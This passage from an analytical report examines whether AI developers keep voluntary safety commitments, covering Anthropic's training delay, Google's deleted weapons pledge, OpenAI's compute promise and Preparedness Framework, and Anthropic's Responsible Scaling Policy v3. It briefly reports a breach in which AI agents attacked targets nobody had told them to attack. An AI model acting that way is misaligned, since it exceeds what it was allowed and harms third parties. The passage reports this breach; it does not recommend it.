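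*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". No law required the delay either, so it is some evidence against the view that only laws or incidents produce costly restraint.

However, the Hugging Face breach had influenced Amodei's thinking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wanted slower progress because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the breach had shown a group of agents attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. He argued that every developer should act as if the breach had happened to it. He also linked to METR's investigation of the breach, so an outside assessor supplied some of the evidence for his view, which is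 different from asking for a delay and getting one.

METR may also have influenced the decision through its report on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, which came out in early November, the month training was due to begin. But Anthropic planned to use the extra weeks for security and alignment, which are only loosely related to the speed of research. Nothing public from inside the company links the report to the decision.

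Expected regulation played an unusual part, because Amodei is asking for it. In his November essay, he proposes a law that would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties and would block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. He calls Anthropic's voluntary steps "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". If that is accurate, the delay was partly meant to influence legislators, whereas the usual theory is that companies act to avoid regulation.

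Critics suspect that Anthropic acted out of self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while it led the race and prepared to sell shares. The leader has something to gain if everyone slows down at once. Self-interest explains the November delay less well, because Anthropic delayed alone and gave its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The money from the sale made the six-week delay easier to afford, but there is no sign that shareholders asked for it.

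Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. But he was not present when those companies made their decisions, and he doesn't name a practice or a rival in the passage. Testing the claim would require picking a practice and checking whether the companies that lost the most recruits over it adopted it first.

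| Possible cause | OpenAI's pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own framework | Strong evidence: a rule from 2025 applied, and OpenAI cited it | Little evidence: Amodei spoke of a higher standard, not of a threshold the model had crossed |
| An incident | Strong evidence: OpenAI named the Hugging Face breach | Indirect evidence: the same breach had helped to convince Amodei by September |
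| Staff | Weak evidence: the letter did not ask for a pause | Weak evidence: Amodei's September essay linked to the letter and used its phrase, but the letter did not ask for a delay |
| Outside assessors | Weak evidence: METR published its investigation after the pause | Some evidence: Amodei cited that investigation |
| Expected regulation | Possible, since Washington had restricted two models in June, but no public evidence links it to the decision | Some evidence: Amodei wants a law and offers Anthropic's steps as an example |

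The evidence suggests that OpenAI's decision resulted from the framework and the breach, and that Anthropic's resulted from its leaders' own judgment, influenced by the breach. Neither company gave in to a demand from the preceding weeks, but older demands may still have mattered. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, so OpenAI's decision in August 2026 owes something to outsiders' earlier arguments. An account that covers only the weeks before a decision will miss this kind of influence.

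### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

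| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all sixteen | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits the company scores it reports.) Eleven companies scored zero. Some may have good security that they prefer not to describe, since most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and audio, but several companies received those points without doing anything because their models don't produce either.

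These scores show how far companies' published behavior matched their promises, but not whether the promises changed it. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' behavior before they signed, or score similar companies that never signed. Their automated search also looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. For example, OpenAI got the point for outside testing, but outsiders had already tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months before it signed.

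Companies also had other reasons to do some of these things. All sixteen report what their models can do, which helps sell the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. The study suggests that the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, safer companies signed sooner, and signing did not necessarily make them safer.

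The promise to share safety information with governments is the most likely to have had a real effect. OpenAI and Anthropic kept it through their 2024 agreements with the American AI Safety Institute, an institute that did not exist when they made the promise. However, only these two of the sixteen companies earned the point for it, and the institute's requests may have mattered more than the promise. The study recommends that companies report what they have done about a commitment soon after making it, partly so that outsiders can judge what they would have done anyway.

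### Success rates in other industries

Research on older industries covers many more cases, but the success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Willard Carleton, James Nelson and Michael Weisbach (1998) studied private negotiations between TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund, and 45 companies in the 1990s. The fund reached an agreement with more than 95 percent of them, usually before any shareholder vote, and the researchers confirmed that at least 87 percent then acted on it. The fund asked for changes in corporate governance, such as confidential voting and more diverse boards, which required little of a company.

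*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, found a much lower rate. It examined 2,152 attempts by a large investor to change the environmental, social or governance practices of 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. The investor recorded success in 18 percent of the attempts, and successful attempts took about a year and a half on average. The researchers had the investor's internal records, so they could count private failures that newspapers would not have reported.

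Monroe Friedman found that about a quarter of 90 American consumer boycotts from the 1970s at least partly achieved their aims. Brayden King (2008) found that boycotts of large US companies between 1990 and 2005 were more likely to win a concession if they got more media coverage. Researchers usually learn of boycotts from the press, so they may miss many that failed.

None of these rates shows how many of the companies would have changed anyway. A study of shareholder votes by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Gine and Maria Guadalupe (2012) came closer by comparing governance proposals that barely won a majority with proposals that barely missed one. Companies in the two groups should be much alike, so later differences between them probably result from the vote. A narrow win raised a company's share price by about 1.3 percent on the day of the vote and made the company more likely to adopt the proposal,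 although the votes were usually advisory.

Nobody can yet use that method on shareholder proposals about AI. The most successful one at a large developer or its main backers was a 2024 proposal on training data at Microsoft, which won about 36 percent of the vote. At Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, founders control the outcome.

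## Do the changes last once they become costly?

An outside demand may achieve little if the company reverses the resulting change a few years later. Most voluntary commitments are easy to keep at first, because they concern contracts nobody has offered yet or models nobody has built. They become harder to keep when doing so means giving up money, computing power or a lead over competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all faced that choice, and several of their promises did not last.

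### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

After the protest over Project Maven, Google listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance under "AI applications we will not pursue". On February 4, 2025, it deleted the whole list. Google now says it aims for human oversight and for work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The old list used almost the same phrase to describe technology that Google would refuse to build. Since the phrase is now a general aim, a contract for targeting software would no longer break a written rule.

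Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a blog post. They pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development, with companies and governments working together, including on national security. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, replied that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch thought the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law.

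Competition explains only part of Google's decision to drop the pledge, since Amazon and Microsoft were already willing to do military work when Google made it. But fewer AI developers were refusing such work by 2025. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had made their models available to US defense agencies that November. The pledge had some effect while it lasted, since it was one of Google's reasons for not bidding on the Pentagon's cloud contract.

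Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon a little over a year after deleting the list. Alex Turner recounts in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis then insisted the company's AI principles "haven't changed", even though their published text had.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if its computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

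Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that it never received anything close to its share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honor the promise. Sam Altman answered that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before, but the original promise was for research on controlling superhuman AI, which is a much narrower category. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026 could count toward the 2024 version but would hardly count toward the original.

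OpenAI never acknowledged a retreat, so it gave no reason for one. It also hasn't published how it divides its computing power, so outsiders can't check whether it retreated.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its own safeguards. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the competitor's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents the clause as a response to a changing industry.

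These conditions would make a retreat visible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The last condition is also weak if the competitor is reckless, since a company can be safer than a reckless rival and still be unsafe. OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause or announcing anything publicly, because its internal safety group ordinarily considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not define how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

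OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause. It had a reason to try to avoid its commitment in August 2026, when Astra came close to the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It slowed development instead of stopping completely. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that some Astra training met its new security requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. It said securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

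OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally rated Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Customers got the model on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Because the formal rating came after OpenAI had set its new requirements, the company can argue that it never broke the rule. On a stricter reading, development should have halted on August 7, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level. Either way, the rule constrained OpenAI somewhat, delaying some of its most important work by several weeks.

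OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. The company was still rewriting it on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally contained the clearest promise of this kind. It required stricter safeguards for more capable models, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the 2023 version, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without that promise.

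| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| If a competitor is less careful | 2023: may loosen limits in an "extreme emergency". 2024: may lower safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic "cannot commit" to following its strictest recommendations alone |
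| Protecting models from state-backed hackers | Expected at the next safety level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in use | Required | Still required |
| Reporting | Mostly on individual models | An overall risk report every three to six months, and public safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and a single company probably couldn't build some of the later safeguards. Anthropic also argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (Futurism).

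Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models by giving staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds. Declaring that it had would have required safeguards the company had no realistic way of building in time. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and some readers of his essay objected that he would profit from the company's success.

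Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had used the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In Habryka's view, this helped the company deflect criticism for joining the race to build more powerful AI. Other critics said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, though he points out that it always reserved the right to revise the policy.

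Habryka and Mowshowitz both think that dropping an unworkable promise was better than pretending to keep it. But Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now offers "no commitments, only statements of intent". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also disliked the change at first. They became more positive because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and because the new risk reports cover some models it uses only internally. They still worry that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work, since it has to bring in outside reviewers only for extremely capable models and heavily redacted reports.

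The argument about competitors is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic gave up the promise based on what it expected them to do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, and Anthropic didn't use the exception for careless competitors in the 2024 version of its own framework. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others push on, "has not yet arisen". Its stronger reason is that it had learned that the thresholds worked poorly.

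### Promises that held

Some voluntary commitments have lasted. The most useful comparisons are cases where a company kept one promise and dropped another at about the same time, because its leaders and finances were much the same for both.

| Company and period | Dropped or weakened | Kept | Who could hold the company to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–2024 | A fifth of its computing power for alignment | Not training on business customers' data unless they agree | Customers with contracts |
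| Anthropic, August 2025 | Not training on individual users' chats unless they agree | The same promise to business customers | Customers with contracts |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The cap on investors' profits | The nonprofit's control of the company | Two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The promise to pause | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Nobody |

OpenAI made both of its 2023 promises before its board changed that November, and it kept the data promise afterward. Business customers would have noticed a breach and could have sued or left, while the Superalignment team could only complain to its own managers. The data promise was also less expensive to keep. It probably made OpenAI money, because losing corporate customers would have been worse than going without data that might have improved its models.

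A contract protects a promise only if the other party wants the company to keep it. Anthropic's limits on military use were also in a contract, but the other party, the Pentagon, was trying to remove them. Anthropic kept them anyway. Pete Hegseth delivered his ultimatum the day version 3.0 took effect. The ultimatum can't have prompted the new policy, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. But within three days Anthropic had dropped one well-known promise and refused to drop another, even though only the second was costing it money at the time.

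The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's leaders still believed in the military limits but no longer believed in the promise to pause. Keeping the limits also meant refusing a particular demand right away, whereas the promise to pause committed Anthropic to an unknown sacrifice in the future. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that promises to take one later.

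Anthropic also kept the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards required work from many parts of the company and sometimes block harmless requests. But Anthropic describes this burden as reasonable, so its decision to keep them doesn't show that it would keep a safeguard that threatened its position.

So far, laws have been better at making developers keep a safety framework than at preventing them from changing what it says. Under SB 53, a large developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies can also separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with SB 53, and it rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) published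 a similar compliance document in May, which applies parts of its *Preparedness Framework* to the California and European rules.

### Broken promises or reasonable revisions

Skeptics conclude from this record that companies keep voluntary promises only while they are easy to keep. OpenAI's computing promise fits that view best, because the company cited no new facts and blamed no competitor. The timing of an earlier change at Anthropic fits it too. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by some employees. Eight days later, it released its first model under that standard. Karnofsky says the broader goal would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be true, but it also means that Anthropic changed the standard when it couldn't meet it.

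Defenders reply that nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for the models of 2026, and that a company which pauses alone may let someone less careful take the lead. They can also point out that after Anthropic dropped its promise, it limited access to Mythos, paused some training and delayed its next model, though no promise required it to. Mowshowitz wrote in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company. The six-week delay may or may not be long enough to count.

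As defenders claim, a published policy lets outsiders see when a company retreats from it. Critics could quote Anthropic's 2023 promise back to it because the company keeps old versions of its policy online. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. Anthropic's page of current and past versions has marked-up comparisons for the first three of those revisions but none for version 3.0, where readers most needed one. Whether outsiders can see a retreat also depends on the promise being specific enough to check. Google's deletion made headlines within hours, while the shortfall at OpenAI came out only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

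We can use Larch, the invented developer, to illustrate what evidence would separate the two views. Suppose it cuts its testing period from 42 days to 14 after losing a contract to a competitor that tests for 14. That is consistent with both views. Suppose the competitor then moves to 42 days. Competition was probably a sincere reason if Larch also returns to 42, and an excuse if it stays at 14. Internal records would help too, particularly if they showed whether managers discussed new evidence about safety or only what the company would lose by waiting. For a promise like OpenAI's, an outside assessor could measure how much computing power the safety teams receive.

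Anthropic may soon face a test of this kind. In version 3.0 it promised that if it had a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is close to that threshold, though the two measures don't match exactly. Anthropic could still avoid the obligation by concluding that a competitor was close behind, and outsiders would need to see its evidence to check that.
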